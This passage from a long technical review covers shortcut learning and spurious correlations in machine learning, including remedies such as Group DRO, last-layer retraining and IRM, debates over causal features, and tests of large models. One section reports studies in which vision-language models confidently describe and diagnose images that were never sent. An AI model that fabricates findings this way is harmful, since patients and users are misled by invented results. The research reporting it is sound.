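| Object photographs from another collection | 2,656 | 800 (30%) |
| Tissue slides from a second new hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) |
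| Wildlife photographs from another location | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
| Sketches instead of photographs and paintings | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |

The fifth step is needed because a search for negative correlations might find some by chance. The X-ray result also held when the search and the check used different families of network, although the correlation became weaker. Randomly chosen subsets kept the positive correlation. The cases that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so the method was not just selecting hard cases. Choosing the cases least similar to the training data did not find the reversed subsets either.

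A negative correlation shows the direction of a relation but not how large the differences in accuracy are. In an invented example, one model scores 71 percent on the subset, which makes up 77 percent of cases, and 50 percent on the rest, while a second model scores 70 and 80 percent. The second is better overall, by 72 to 66 percent, and only one point worse on the subset. In Jarvis (2026), *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, makes a stronger claim than a negative correlation alone can support when she says that the best average model could be the worst for 6 to 75 percent of the new data.

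A reversed relation also doesn't prove that shortcuts caused it. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to produce one. Wrong labels in the new data could have a similar effect, because a better model would disagree with them more often. It is hard to believe that most of the 55,000 X-rays had wrong labels, but wrong labels are a more plausible explanation for the 250 sketches. The preprint described accuracy on the line as "often" an artifact of averaging, while the published abstract says only that it "can be" one.

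OODSelect also does little to identify the feature responsible. In the X-ray subset, 68 percent of patients belonged to a category of lung-lining conditions, compared with 61 percent overall. This suggests which patients are affected, but it doesn't explain what misled the models. AI models gave inconsistent descriptions of what set the image subsets apart. The method also needs labelled cases from the new setting and up to 4,200 trained models, so a hospital that has bought a single model cannot run OODSelect, although it can use published subsets.

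### What the practical tests can reveal

Most organizations have to rely on simpler tests, which answer different questions.

| Test | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting from metadata alone | That a high score is possible without the content | Cues that nobody recorded |
| Auditing the data | Which recorded attributes could serve as shortcuts | Whether a given model uses them |
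| Altering one feature | Whether a model's output depends on that feature | Features nobody thought to alter |
| Heat maps | Which parts of an input influenced the output | What the model detected there |
| External validation | How accurate the model is in another setting | Shortcuts that also work there |

In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) used metadata (recorded facts such as an article's date or source) to examine a popular collection of real and fake news articles. Classifiers trained on this collection routinely score above 0.98 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is high only if a model catches most fake articles and rarely flags real ones. A classifier given only each article's subject category scored 1, because the real and fake articles had no categories in common.

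The underdetermination argument applies to this data set because all the real articles came from one news agency and the fake ones from other outlets. As Verma points out, the collection has no pairs of true and false articles from the same publisher, so no score computed on it can distinguish a model that recognizes falsehood from one that recognizes a publisher's style.

Predicting the label from metadata alone provides a baseline, as ranking patients by hospital alone did for the pneumonia network. A perfect metadata score does not prove that a text model uses the same cue, since the model's input may not include the category. A high score can also be legitimate, as when a patient's age predicts a disease.

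*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents a more systematic data audit called G-AUDIT, which works for images, text and tables. For each recorded attribute, G-AUDIT estimates how much the attribute helps predict the answer and how easily a model could detect it in the input. An attribute needs both properties to serve as a shortcut, and the hospital attribute had both in the pneumonia data.

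Drenkow and colleagues describe the audit's output as hypotheses about sources of bias. Someone still has to decide whether an attribute's relation to the answer is likely to change and test whether the model relies on that relation. The audit can take place before anyone trains a model, when it is still possible to collect better data.

The most direct way to find out whether a finished model relies on a feature is to change that feature alone and see whether the predictions change. Swapping the markers on COVID-19 X-rays, for example, changed the predictions. D'Amour and colleagues tested language models that rate how alike two sentences are. They measured how much more similar each model rated "a doctor is walking" to "a woman is walking" than to "a man is walking", and repeated this for other professions. Across 100 models with similar test scores, the correlation between this difference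 and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so the models relied on gender to very different degrees.

This kind of test works less well when a shortcut consists of many weak cues. Verma deleted the 1,000 words that most influenced a simple classifier, and its F1 fell only from 0.981 to 0.926. The remaining words still carried the publishers' style. The test also can't show that a feature is spurious. It would have revealed how asthma affected the pneumonia model's predictions, but not why acting on those predictions was dangerous.

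Heat maps colour the parts of an input that most influenced a prediction. They are useful when a shortcut has a definite place, like the markers in the COVID-19 X-rays, but less so when the cue is everywhere in the input. If a map of a photoacoustic image highlights only the diseased tissue, the model may still be responding to the scanner's noise in that tissue. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues note that models can predict patients' race from chest X-rays using features that people have not been able to perceive. A heat map that highlights nothing suspicious is therefore weak evidence that the model uses no shortcut, though a suspicious one is a good reason to alter the highlighted feature and see what happens.

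External validation is the only test in the table that measures accuracy in another setting, and its usefulness depends on the setting chosen. Verma trained a neural network to detect fake news using articles on some topics, then tested it on others. Its F1 was 0.9995 on held-out articles from the training topics but 0.26 on the new topics, where it labelled almost everything fake. Part of the drop came from a smaller share of fake articles and a poorly placed threshold; with the best possible threshold, F1 would have been 0.80. A test on later articles revealed almost none of this weakness, because the publishers' styles had not changed. When Verma tested the models on a separate collection of short political statements, their AUCs were between 0.54 and 0.57, close to guessing. That collection also differed in length and format, so the low scores can't be attributed to publisher style alone.

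Passing at several sites is better evidence than passing at one, but the number of sites needed is larger than many validation studies can manage. If a model would fail at a share q of the hospitals that will use it, its chance of passing at ten chosen at random is about (1 − q)¹⁰, which is 5 percent when q is 0.26. Ten passes therefore cannot rule out, at the usual 95 percent level, failure at a quarter of all hospitals. Ruling out a failure rate of 5 percent or more takes passes at 59 hospitals. The calculation also assumes that each hospital's test would detect a failure, which an average score may not do, and that the hospitals do not change after the test.

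## Training methods meant to remove the reliance

A developer who finds a shortcut can try to train a model that does not rely on it. As the two worlds of camels and cows showed, the training data alone cannot determine which feature to trust, so the method needs another source of information, such as group labels, records of which environment each case came from, or an assumption about what stable features are like.

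### Group labels

Suppose someone has labelled every training case by group, such as the four combinations of bird and background in Waterbirds. The simplest remedy is reweighting, which makes every group count equally however few cases it has. If R_g is the average loss on group g and there are G groups, reweighting minimizes

(1/G) Σ R_g(f)

Group distributionally robust optimization, or Group DRO, minimizes the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

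min over f of max over g of R_g(f)

In Li's two-feature model, ordinary training selects the shortcut because its average error is only 10 percent. But the shortcut fails in every conflict case, so its error is 50 percent under reweighting, which averages the groups equally, and 100 percent under Group DRO, which uses the worst group's error. Both methods therefore select the stable rule, which errs on 22.5 percent of each group. The two methods can also select different rules. If one rule errs on 0 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other, and a second rule errs on 22 percent of both, reweighting selects the first rule and Group DRO selects the second.

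*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes how Group DRO, in practice, trains on all groups at every step but gives more weight to groups that have had high losses. It can also add C/√n to a group's loss, where n is the number of cases in the group and C is an adjustable constant, because models tend to do worse on new cases from small groups. The amount added for a group of 8 images is then seven times the amount added for a group of 392.

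Both methods fail when a network has memorized every training image, because its loss is then close to zero in every group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined Group DRO with an unusually strong penalty on large weights. Worst-group accuracy rose from 60 to about 85 percent on Waterbirds and from 41 to about 87 percent on CelebA, while average accuracy fell by about one point.

### Retraining the last layer

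Group DRO needs a group label for every training case. In 2022 Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson proposed a cheaper method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), that needs labels for only a small set. A network's last layer computes a weighted sum of the features that the earlier layers produce:

score = w · φ(x)

DFR leaves φ alone and replaces w:

1. Train the network in the ordinary way.
2. Take some labelled cases, preferably ones held out from that training, and keep an equal number from each group.
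3. Fit new last-layer weights to this balanced set.

DFR reached a worst-group accuracy of about 93 percent on Waterbirds and 88 percent on CelebA, roughly as good as Group DRO. If the earlier layers had learned only the background, no choice of w could have separated waterbirds on land from landbirds on land. The networks therefore already had features that distinguished the birds, but the original last layer gave them too little weight. Some of those features may have come from pretraining on ImageNet, which contains many kinds of bird, rather than from Waterbirds.

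The smallest group limits how much data DFR can use. If only eight labelled images show a waterbird on land, the balanced set has 32 images.

### Several environments

Group labels are available only if somebody already knows the spurious feature. It is often easier to find out which hospital or year each case came from. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses such records to apply the invariance criterion to features that a network learns for itself. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, state its objective, which again splits the model into features φ and a classifier w:

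minimize Σ R_e(w ∘ φ) over the training environments e

subject to w being the best classifier on φ in every environment

Arjovsky and colleagues demonstrated IRM on Colored MNIST, a dataset of coloured digits that Pezeshki and colleagues later used to study gradient starvation. Colour predicts the label correctly 90 percent of the time in one training environment, 80 percent in the other and 10 percent in the test environment, while shape predicts it correctly 75 percent of the time in all three.

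The ideal weight on a feature that is right with probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)). For colour, this weight is 2.2 in one training environment and 1.4 in the other, so no single weight is best in both. For shape, it is 1.1 in both. IRM's constraint therefore rules out colour, even though colour predicts better than shape in each training environment.

Enforcing the constraint exactly is impractical for a neural network, so the usual version of IRM adds a penalty. For each environment, the penalty is the square of how quickly the loss would change if all the model's scores grew or shrank slightly. With a weight of 1.7 on colour, one environment's loss would fall if the scores grew and the other's would fall if they shrank, so both add to the penalty.

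Ordinary training scored about 87 percent on the training environments and 17 percent on the test. IRM scored about 71 and 67 percent.

This success depends on having suitable environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues showed in 2020 that, in a linear setting, IRM can fail unless there are more environments than spurious features, so a model with 50 spurious features could need data from more than 50 hospitals. They also showed that a nonlinear model can come very close to satisfying the constraint in training yet behave like an ordinary model on sufficiently different data. Kamath and colleagues found in 2021 that, even in a simplified version of the coloured-digit problem, the practical penalty can allow models that the exact constraint would rule out, and the result can be worse than ordinary training.

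The strength of a penalty is also hard to choose. Risk extrapolation (REx), a related method, minimizes the sum of the environments' losses plus β times their variance. In Li's model, if ρ is 0.90 at one hospital and 0.70 at another, the shortcut errs on 5 percent of cases at the first and 15 percent at the second, while the stable rule errs on 22.5 percent at both. If the loss is the error rate, REx selects the stable rule only when β is above 100. A developer who tuned β for accuracy on held-out patients from those hospitals would choose a smaller value, because the shortcut is more accurate there.

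### Generative classifiers

Most classifiers learn P(y|x), the probability of each answer given the input. A generative classifier instead learns P(x|y), what the inputs for each answer look like, and then applies Bayes' rule:

prediction = the y with the largest P(x|y) × P(y)

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, argue that modeling the whole image makes a classifier less likely to rely on shortcuts. Once an ordinary classifier has learned to use the water, gradient starvation can keep it from learning much about the bird. A model of the whole image can still reduce its loss by learning to represent the bird as well.

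For images, they used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. To classify a picture, a program adds noise to it, has the model estimate that noise under each possible label, and picks the label with the smallest average error over many repetitions. For text, they trained a language model on passages that each began with a marker for their class. The predicted class is the one whose marker makes the passage most probable.

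They compared these models with models trained in the ordinary way and with two remedies that need no group labels. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains one model, then trains a second with extra weight on the cases where the first had high losses. Class balancing shows the model examples of each class equally often.

| Test | Ordinary training | JTT | Class balancing | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
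| Waterbirds, worst group | 32.2% | 32.9% | 31.6% | 79.4% |
| CelebA hair colour, worst group | 50.5% | 42.1% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Tumour detection, new hospital | 78.3% | 65.8% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| Satellite images, worst region in a later period | 27.5% | 31.8% | 26.1% | 35.8% |
| Abusive online comments, worst group | 53.3% | 55.6% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

The generative classifiers did best on all five benchmarks, but their advantage varied a lot and was only half a point over class balancing on CelebA. Every model in the comparison started from random weights, which helps explain why ordinary training scored only 32.2 percent on Waterbirds when Sagawa and colleagues' pretrained network reached 60.0. Group DRO, with pretraining and group labels, did better on Waterbirds than the generative classifier.

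Further experiments support the proposed explanation. On the comments, the updates from majority cases soon shrank towards zero in the ordinary model but not in the generative one. Training an ordinary classifier to model both the text and the label did not help, so the benefit did not come simply from learning more about the text. Larger ordinary image networks did no better on Waterbirds either.

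Li, Kumar and Pathak say that running generative classifiers currently takes too much computation to be practical, especially for diffusion models, which must process each picture many times for every possible answer. The generative classifier was also less accurate overall on the comments, averaging 79.8 percent compared with 90.6 percent for ordinary training, so it made about twice as many errors.

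Generative classifiers also depend on an assumption, which a simple example makes visible. Suppose the stable feature averages +1 for one answer and −1 for the other, with standard deviation σ, and the spurious feature is +1 or −1 and right 90 percent of the time. Linear discriminant analysis, a classic generative method, weights each independent feature by the difference between its two averages divided by its variance:

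stable weight = 2/σ²

spurious weight = 1.6/0.36 ≈ 4.4

With σ = 0.15, the stable feature's weight is about 89 and the spurious feature has little effect. With σ = 0.6, the stable weight is only 5.6, and the model gets about 63 percent of conflict cases right. In simulations with a similar design, Li, Kumar and Pathak found that the generative method did better than logistic regression on conflict cases at σ = 0.15 and worse at 0.6. The method gives more weight to features that vary little within a class, so it will help when the stable feature is more consistent than the spurious one. But diagnoses often depend on subtle and variable signs, while a hospital's marker looks the same every time.

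### Independent comparisons

Researchers who introduce a method choose the data, the competing methods and how to tune them. To compare methods on an equal footing, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed in 2020, a common test bench for methods that are supposed to generalize to new environments. The methods they tested included IRM, which both had helped invent. None consistently beat carefully tuned ordinary training.

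Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, compared 26 algorithms and trained more than 100,000 models. They used the labelled attributes in five data sets to create spurious correlations, shortages of some kinds of image, attribute values missing from training, and combinations of these. They also tested the algorithms on wildlife photographs, satellite images and tumour slides, where several shifts occur together naturally. The table gives average accuracy across all the shifts.

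| Method | Created shifts, from scratch | Created shifts, pretrained | Natural shifts, from scratch | Natural shifts, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.4% | 81.5% | 53.9% | 61.6% |
| AutoAug | 69.7% | 85.9% | 52.2% | 70.3% |
| Group DRO | 63.3% | 81.2% | 48.2% | 64.4% |
| IRM | 59.8% | 80.3% | 39.5% | 57.9% |

Pretraining on ImageNet helped far more than Group DRO or IRM. Augmentation methods such as AutoAug, which randomly alter training images, for instance by rotating or recolouring them, usually helped too, but not on natural shifts when the network was trained from scratch. Some of the benefit of augmentation may be specific to these tests, because several of the artificial shifts involved colour, which augmentation can change.

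Spurious correlations were the hardest of the created shifts, and adding other shifts to them made little difference. The averages therefore obscure how each method performed on spurious correlations, the problem Group DRO was designed for, but they do show that Group DRO is not a general remedy for unfamiliar data.

Delzer and Bender tested methods for correcting a network's reliance on spurious correlations, under conditions meant to resemble medical research. Most of their training sets had only 800 images, with eight in each rare group. They trained a network on each set in the ordinary way and then tried to correct it, giving DFR and Group DRO the true group labels. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

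| Task and spurious feature | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| Smiling; watermark | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 51.2% |
| Blond hair; gender | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% | 52.1% |
| Cancer in tissue; hospital's colours | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% | 45.9% |
| The same, with one rare group instead of two | 42.1% | 60.5% | 75.6% | 36.2% |
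| Maturity of ovarian follicles; size | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

In counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), a program alters an image until the network changes its answer, and a teacher then judges whether the right answer has changed too. If only the watermark is different, the altered image goes into the training data with its original label. CFKD had the best average across groups on six of the study's nine data sets.

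That result deserves somewhat less weight because Bender helped develop CFKD and the teacher was a network trained on data without the spurious correlation. A developer with such data could train on it directly. The intended teacher is a human expert, who would have to judge several altered versions of every image. The expert's judgments also give CFKD its extra information, and the method can work even when the training data contain no conflict cases.

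The conditions were unfavourable to DFR. To treat the methods equally, Delzer and Bender refitted the last layer on images the network had already seen. The network usually classified all 32 of them correctly, so there was little left to learn. On the follicle data, which provided 93 images per group, DFR had the highest worst-group accuracy in the table.

Getting group labels is a bigger obstacle in practice. The researchers also tried to find the groups automatically, by clustering heat maps of the network's decisions, but got no usable labels for four of the nine data sets. Choosing among corrected models was also unreliable, because most validation sets had two images in each rare group, so a model's measured accuracy on that group could only be 0, 50 or 100 percent.

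The large gains on Waterbirds and CelebA required someone to name the spurious feature, label the groups and find enough conflict cases. Someone who can do this may also be able to collect more of these cases, which would help any of these methods.

### The case for causal features

Another approach is to train the model only on inputs that cause the outcome. If the outcome's relationship to its direct causes stays the same and the data include all of those causes, a model based on them has the lowest possible worst-case error over arbitrarily large changes to the features.

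Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove a result that seems to strengthen this case. They consider an agent whose decisions, such as predictions, do not affect its environment. If the agent decides optimally under every shift in a large class, then in almost all such problems its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct the causal model of the factors that determine its success. If its decisions are only nearly optimal, the reconstruction is approximate.

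The proof uses the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose the agent should carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is above 20 percent, and shifts force dry weather on a growing share of days. If the agent stops carrying the umbrella once half the days are forced to be dry, the original chance of rain must have been 40 percent. If forcing a barometer's needle down does not change that switching point, the needle does not cause rain.

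The theorem requires an agent to perform well under every mixture of simple interventions on the relevant variables, which is much more than performing well in a few new hospitals. The agent is also, in effect, told which shift has occurred. A causal model of a disease includes its symptoms, and an agent with such a model could use a symptom wherever it knew that the symptom's relation to the disease still held. The theorem is therefore not a reason to discard features that are not causes.

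### The case for using every feature

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the selection of causal features on 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, they used existing research to pick features that almost certainly influence the outcome, plus a broader set of arguably causal ones. They trained many kinds of model on each set and tested them on data from the training distribution and from new settings.

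For diabetes, the strict set had four of the 25 features: education, former smoking, sex and marital status. Obesity and exercise were only arguably causal, because a diagnosis can also change how people live. High blood pressure and heart disease counted as consequences of diabetes.

In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature were more accurate than models that used only causal ones, in both old and new settings. They also lost no more accuracy between settings. Adding consequences of the outcome to the causal features improved accuracy in new settings. IRM and REx generally did no better than standard models restricted to causal or arguably causal features.

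This is strong evidence against discarding features by default, though some comparisons were lopsided. In two tasks based on intensive-care records, the strict set had five of the 7,491 features. Nastl and Hardt say their results don't contradict the theory but show that its assumptions rarely hold in data like these. They want supporters of causal methods to produce real data sets on which the methods succeed.

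Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) replied in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* that the tasks contained little of the kind of shift that causal features protect against. In the three tasks with the largest gaps, the relation to the outcome had changed considerably for many features labelled causal and hardly at all for many of the others. For example, place of birth was labelled a cause of income, but its relation to income differed between settings.

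They also simulated an outcome

y = ax + s(b · r) + noise

where x is the causal feature, r stands for the other features, and s is 1 in training. With s still at 1 in the test, a model that used everything did better. With s at −1, the model that used only x did better. If r averages zero and is independent of x, the full model's extra squared error is proportional to (1 − s)² and the causal model's to s². The two are equal at s = 0.5, so the relation between r and the outcome has to lose more than half its strength before ignoring r pays off.

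### Hidden common causes

Reddy and colleagues (2026) offer a more general explanation. Data sets often lack a variable that affects both the recorded features and the outcome. When that variable differs between environments, the relation between a recorded cause and the outcome can change.

Suppose a higher dose of a drug improves recovery within each hospital, but hospitals with sicker patients give higher doses. In the combined records, patients on higher doses may do worse because they tend to be sicker. A model that uses only the dose, a true cause of recovery, then predicts worse recovery at higher doses. In a simulation with this structure, known as Simpson's paradox, Reddy and colleagues found that IRM, REx and Group DRO produced errors similar to those of ordinary training.

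A blood test that reflects severity would help, even if its result has no effect on recovery, because it stands in for the missing variable. Information about the hospital, such as its average dose, can also help. In the simulation, summaries of each environment restored the correct direction of the relation, and a feature related to the hidden variable improved predictions further. Non-causal features can therefore help in new settings, but the blood test could make the model's predictions worse in a hospital where its relation to severity is different.

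The remaining disagreement is partly about whether to protect against the worst possible change, as causal features do, or to predict well in one particular setting, as a hospital needs to do for its own patients. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) consider a developer who has plenty of old data and a few labelled cases from the new setting. In their example, a model predicts skin cancer for patients with different skin tones. One symptom is known to vary with skin tone, while another may or may not. The developer can train one model on the causes alone and another on the causes plus the second symptom, then use the new cases to choose between them.

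For linear regression, they prove that this works if the candidates' errors in the new setting differ by more than roughly

ln(number of candidates) / (number of new labelled cases)

and if there are enough old data and the inputs have not changed too much. In favourable conditions, the number of new cases needed grows in proportion to d, the number of features, instead of d/ε, where ε is the acceptable excess error. With 20 features and an ε of 0.01, that is the difference between something on the order of 20 cases and 2,000, ignoring constants. If the candidates' errors are closer together than the threshold, no method can reliably tell which is better.

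Large shifts tend to widen the differences between the candidate models' errors, so causal knowledge is most useful when a relation has changed a lot. This is consistent with causal features failing in Nastl and Hardt's tasks and succeeding when Machlanski and colleagues reversed a correlation. Before adopting a model, a hospital therefore has reason to label some of its own cases and to use doctors' knowledge of causes to choose which models to compare on those cases.

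## Whether larger, general-purpose models escape the problem

Most of the failures so far come from models trained for one task, often on data from only a few sources. Large general-purpose models learn from text and images collected across the internet, and many write out their reasoning before they answer. Optimists argue that this removes the problem, because few spurious correlations hold across so much material and explicit reasoning can catch the rest. Sceptics reply that these models still rely on spurious cues, but ones that nobody has checked.

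### What broad data can remove

Li's two-feature model shows how training on broader data could help. Ordinary training produces a model that relies on the spurious feature only if ρ, averaged over the training data, is greater than γ, the same measure for the stable feature. Suppose γ is 0.55 and developers pool the records of ten hospitals of equal size. A marker on the X-rays has a ρ of 0.80 at five of them and 0, no better than a coin toss, at the other five. The average is 0.40, which is below γ, so the trained model relies on the stable feature.

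Chest drains are a harder case because doctors everywhere insert them to treat collapsed lungs. If ρ is 0.80 at every hospital, as it might be, adding more hospitals won't change it. More data helps only if it includes cases that break the correlation.

Text can also help by supplying the outside knowledge that the photographs of camels on sand lacked. A general-purpose model's training text contains a lot of this knowledge, including the facts that camels can walk on grass and that doctors insert a drain after the diagnosis. Only tests can show whether a model applies such knowledge to a particular image.

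### Diagnosis from case records

*Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reports the most striking medical result in favour of general-purpose models. Its system, MAI-DxO, has several AI agents play a panel of doctors who ask questions, order tests and challenge each other's conclusions. It correctly diagnosed 83 percent of 304 very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, compared with 36 percent for generalist physicians with reference materials. On 325 more typical emergency department cases, it scored 80 percent and the physicians scored 47 percent.

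Most of that accuracy comes from the underlying language model. According to UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*, GPT-5 alone, with a short prompt, got 78.9 percent of the hard cases right. The panel added about four points and cut the estimated cost of $8,400 per case by about $3,000, but it made no significant difference on the emergency cases. GPT-5 was not fitted to one hospital's records, yet it did well on two quite different kinds of case, as the optimists would predict.

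The comparison with doctors did not include the specialists or teams who usually handle cases this hard. *Microsoft says its AI shows ‘higher diagnostic accuracy’ than doctors in tests* (2026) notes that another AI agent answered the system's questions from existing records. Earlier doctors had already chosen which questions and tests went into those records, so part of the diagnostic work was done. An average over 629 cases also cannot show how well the system handles conflict cases.

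*Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026) reports that Microsoft plans to test the system at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The emergency cases in the study came from that hospital's records, so the trial will test the system on live patients but not in a new hospital.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Recent results in mathematics are a different kind of evidence. The 3-SAT problem is to determine whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of logical conditions, each involving three variables. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that the time needed to solve it must grow exponentially with the number of variables. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with a computer-checked proof. Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). An internal Claude model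 had found the core algorithm with no human input.

Many published results had assumed the hypothesis, so a system that only reproduced the patterns in its training text would have tended towards the wrong answer. This makes it something like a conflict case. The refutation is strong evidence that current systems are not mere curve fitters, if that means systems that can only repeat what usually goes together. Pearl's complaint about curve fitting was narrower. It concerned questions about causes and interventions, which a theorem about algorithms does not settle.

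Success also depends heavily on the checker. Suppose a model writes a correct proof once in every 1,000 independent attempts. After 5,000 attempts, there is a 99 percent chance that at least one is correct, and the checker will find it. The checker will reject a wrong proof based on a shortcut, so that proof wastes only computing time. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, but they do not have to trust the model.

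Doctors have no such checker for a diagnosis. If a model generates 5,000 diagnoses for a patient, they could agree because they all rely on the same shortcut. Laboratory tests can confirm some diagnoses, but no program could have checked whether the pneumonia patients with asthma would survive at home. Unlike the validity of a proof, the relation between a symptom and a disease can also change from one hospital or year to another.

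### Descriptions of images that were never sent

Vision-language models take images and text as input and answer in text. In *MIRAGE*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) sent these models 200 questions about images without attaching the images. The questions covered 20 categories, from medical scans to street scenes. A "mirage" is an answer that describes the missing image with no sign of doubt.

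The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced mirages more than 60 percent of the time on average. The University of Virginia's *mirage lesson plan* gives rates of 81 percent for GPT-5.1, 86 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 90.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Adding instructions common in model evaluations raised the rate to 90 to 100 percent for most models.

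Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without providing any images. It named diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, more often than it gave normal findings and refusals combined. If a photograph of a mole failed to upload, the patient could still get a cancer diagnosis.

A mirage can also be correct. Asadi and colleagues tested four models on six standard benchmarks and found that without images, the models kept 70 to 80 percent of their usual accuracy on average. This ratio overstates the problem because some of the correct answers are guesses. One of the radiology benchmarks has only yes-or-no questions, so a model that scores 70 percent on it with images and guesses at random without them would keep about 71 percent of its accuracy.

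In a further experiment, the researchers trained a small text-only language model on about 573,000 multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, it outscored every leading vision-language model tested and beat radiologists by more than 10 percent on average. The wording of the questions predicts the answers because of how people built the benchmark, which makes the wording a spurious feature.

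That experiment shows that the cue exists, but not that a leading model relies on it when it has the image. More direct evidence comes from a microscopy benchmark with five options per question. Asadi and colleagues removed every question that GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 3 Pro had answered correctly without the images, which left 240 of 1,042. With images, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5 percent on the full benchmark but 15.4 percent on the remaining questions, slightly below the 20 percent expected from guessing. Such a score would be expected if the text of those questions suggested a wrong answer and the model chose it despite the image.

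The removal was crude, however. If three models guessed at random, at least one would be right on about 49 percent of five-option questions, so many of the discarded questions may have contained no clues to the answer. Hard or wrongly labelled questions were also more likely to remain. Asadi and colleagues do not claim that models never use images, and in Live Science's *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate their findings*, Asadi calls the models "very good at interpreting images."

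*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) traces mirages to training data that contain no missing or mismatched images. Its remedy is to train models to decline when a question is paired with a blank or wrong image. Across ten base models, this cut the mirage rate on such images from 45–88 percent to 3–18 percent. Mirages on blank images disappeared, and most of those that remained involved a real image of the right kind but not the one the question was about, such as another patient's scan. The trained models also declined some questions about valid images. *Mirage Probes* (2026) found that simple classifiers could partly detect mirage behaviour from the internal activations of two open models, which might eventually provide a warning without retraining.

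### Umbrellas on sunny days

An image can mislead a model too. Someone may carry an umbrella in bright sunshine, and a model may answer that it is raining. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, collected 124 such cues from the mistakes of a general-purpose model:

1. They gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images and kept the 11,225 it got wrong.
2. GPT-4o attributed 1,717 of these errors to a spurious feature, and human reviewers agreed in 194 cases.
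3. For each of those cases, an image generator made ten pictures with the misleading feature and ten without it. The right answer was the same in both sets.
4. They kept the 124 cases in which the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 percentage points or more.

On the original photographs, all 15 models scored below the 40.7 percent expected from guessing, and the best scored 37.9 percent. But the researchers had chosen questions with a tempting wrong answer that GPT-4o had already picked, so the generated pictures are a somewhat fairer test. OpenAI's reasoning models o4-mini and o3 did best on those, with 51.5 and 50.0 percent, compared with 82.0 and 85.5 percent on ordinary questions from the same benchmarks.

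Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the generated pictures only a little, from 42.9 to 48.4 percent. A prompt that warned of misleading features and asked the model to list them first raised it to 58.1 percent. So the model could use some of the relevant information but did not do so unprompted.

Training on varied cues had a much larger effect. Yang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on generated pictures with some of the cues, then tested it on photographs with other cues. Its accuracy on the photographs rose from 35.2 to 78.4 percent, which suggests that a model can learn to resist misleading features in general. But its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81.2 to 67.2 percent.

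Yang and colleagues suspect that the model had been using shortcuts to answer ordinary questions. Or it may have learned a new shortcut, since the obvious answer was wrong in every training picture and a model could do well by always rejecting it. Mixing ordinary questions into the training set reduced the damage, with accuracy then at 64.8 percent on the misleading photographs and 74.5 percent on ordinary questions.

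### Sentence patterns that stand in for a subject

Language models can pick up cues that few people would think to check, such as the order of parts of speech in a sentence. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model answered "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a nonsensical question with the same part-of-speech pattern as "Where is Paris located?"

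The researchers deliberately created the shortcut by writing training sentences in which each type of fact, such as a city's country or a film's genre, had its own sentence pattern. They trained three sizes of the OLMo-2 model on them, then tested facts in their usual pattern and in a pattern from another subject.

| Model | Usual pattern | Borrowed pattern | Usual pattern, opposite meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
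| OLMo-2 1B | 93% | 42% | 90% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 92% | 51% | 90% |
| OLMo-2 13B | 94% | 40% | 93% |

The last column shows how often the model still produced the original answer after the researchers replaced key words with their opposites. The models had already learned from about 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of general text, but they still learned a shortcut from 21,606 narrow examples. The largest model was no more resistant than the smallest.

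The evidence is weaker for models that Shaib and colleagues did not train themselves. GPT-4o's accuracy at judging the mood of tweets fell from 69 percent on familiar patterns to 36 percent on unfamiliar ones. But they counted a pattern as familiar if the model had answered correctly with its original wording, and as unfamiliar if it had not, so some drop was likely whatever caused the original errors. They call their GPT-4o and Llama 4 results speculative because they could not confirm what data those models were trained on. They also tested no reasoning models.

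### Robots that follow the background

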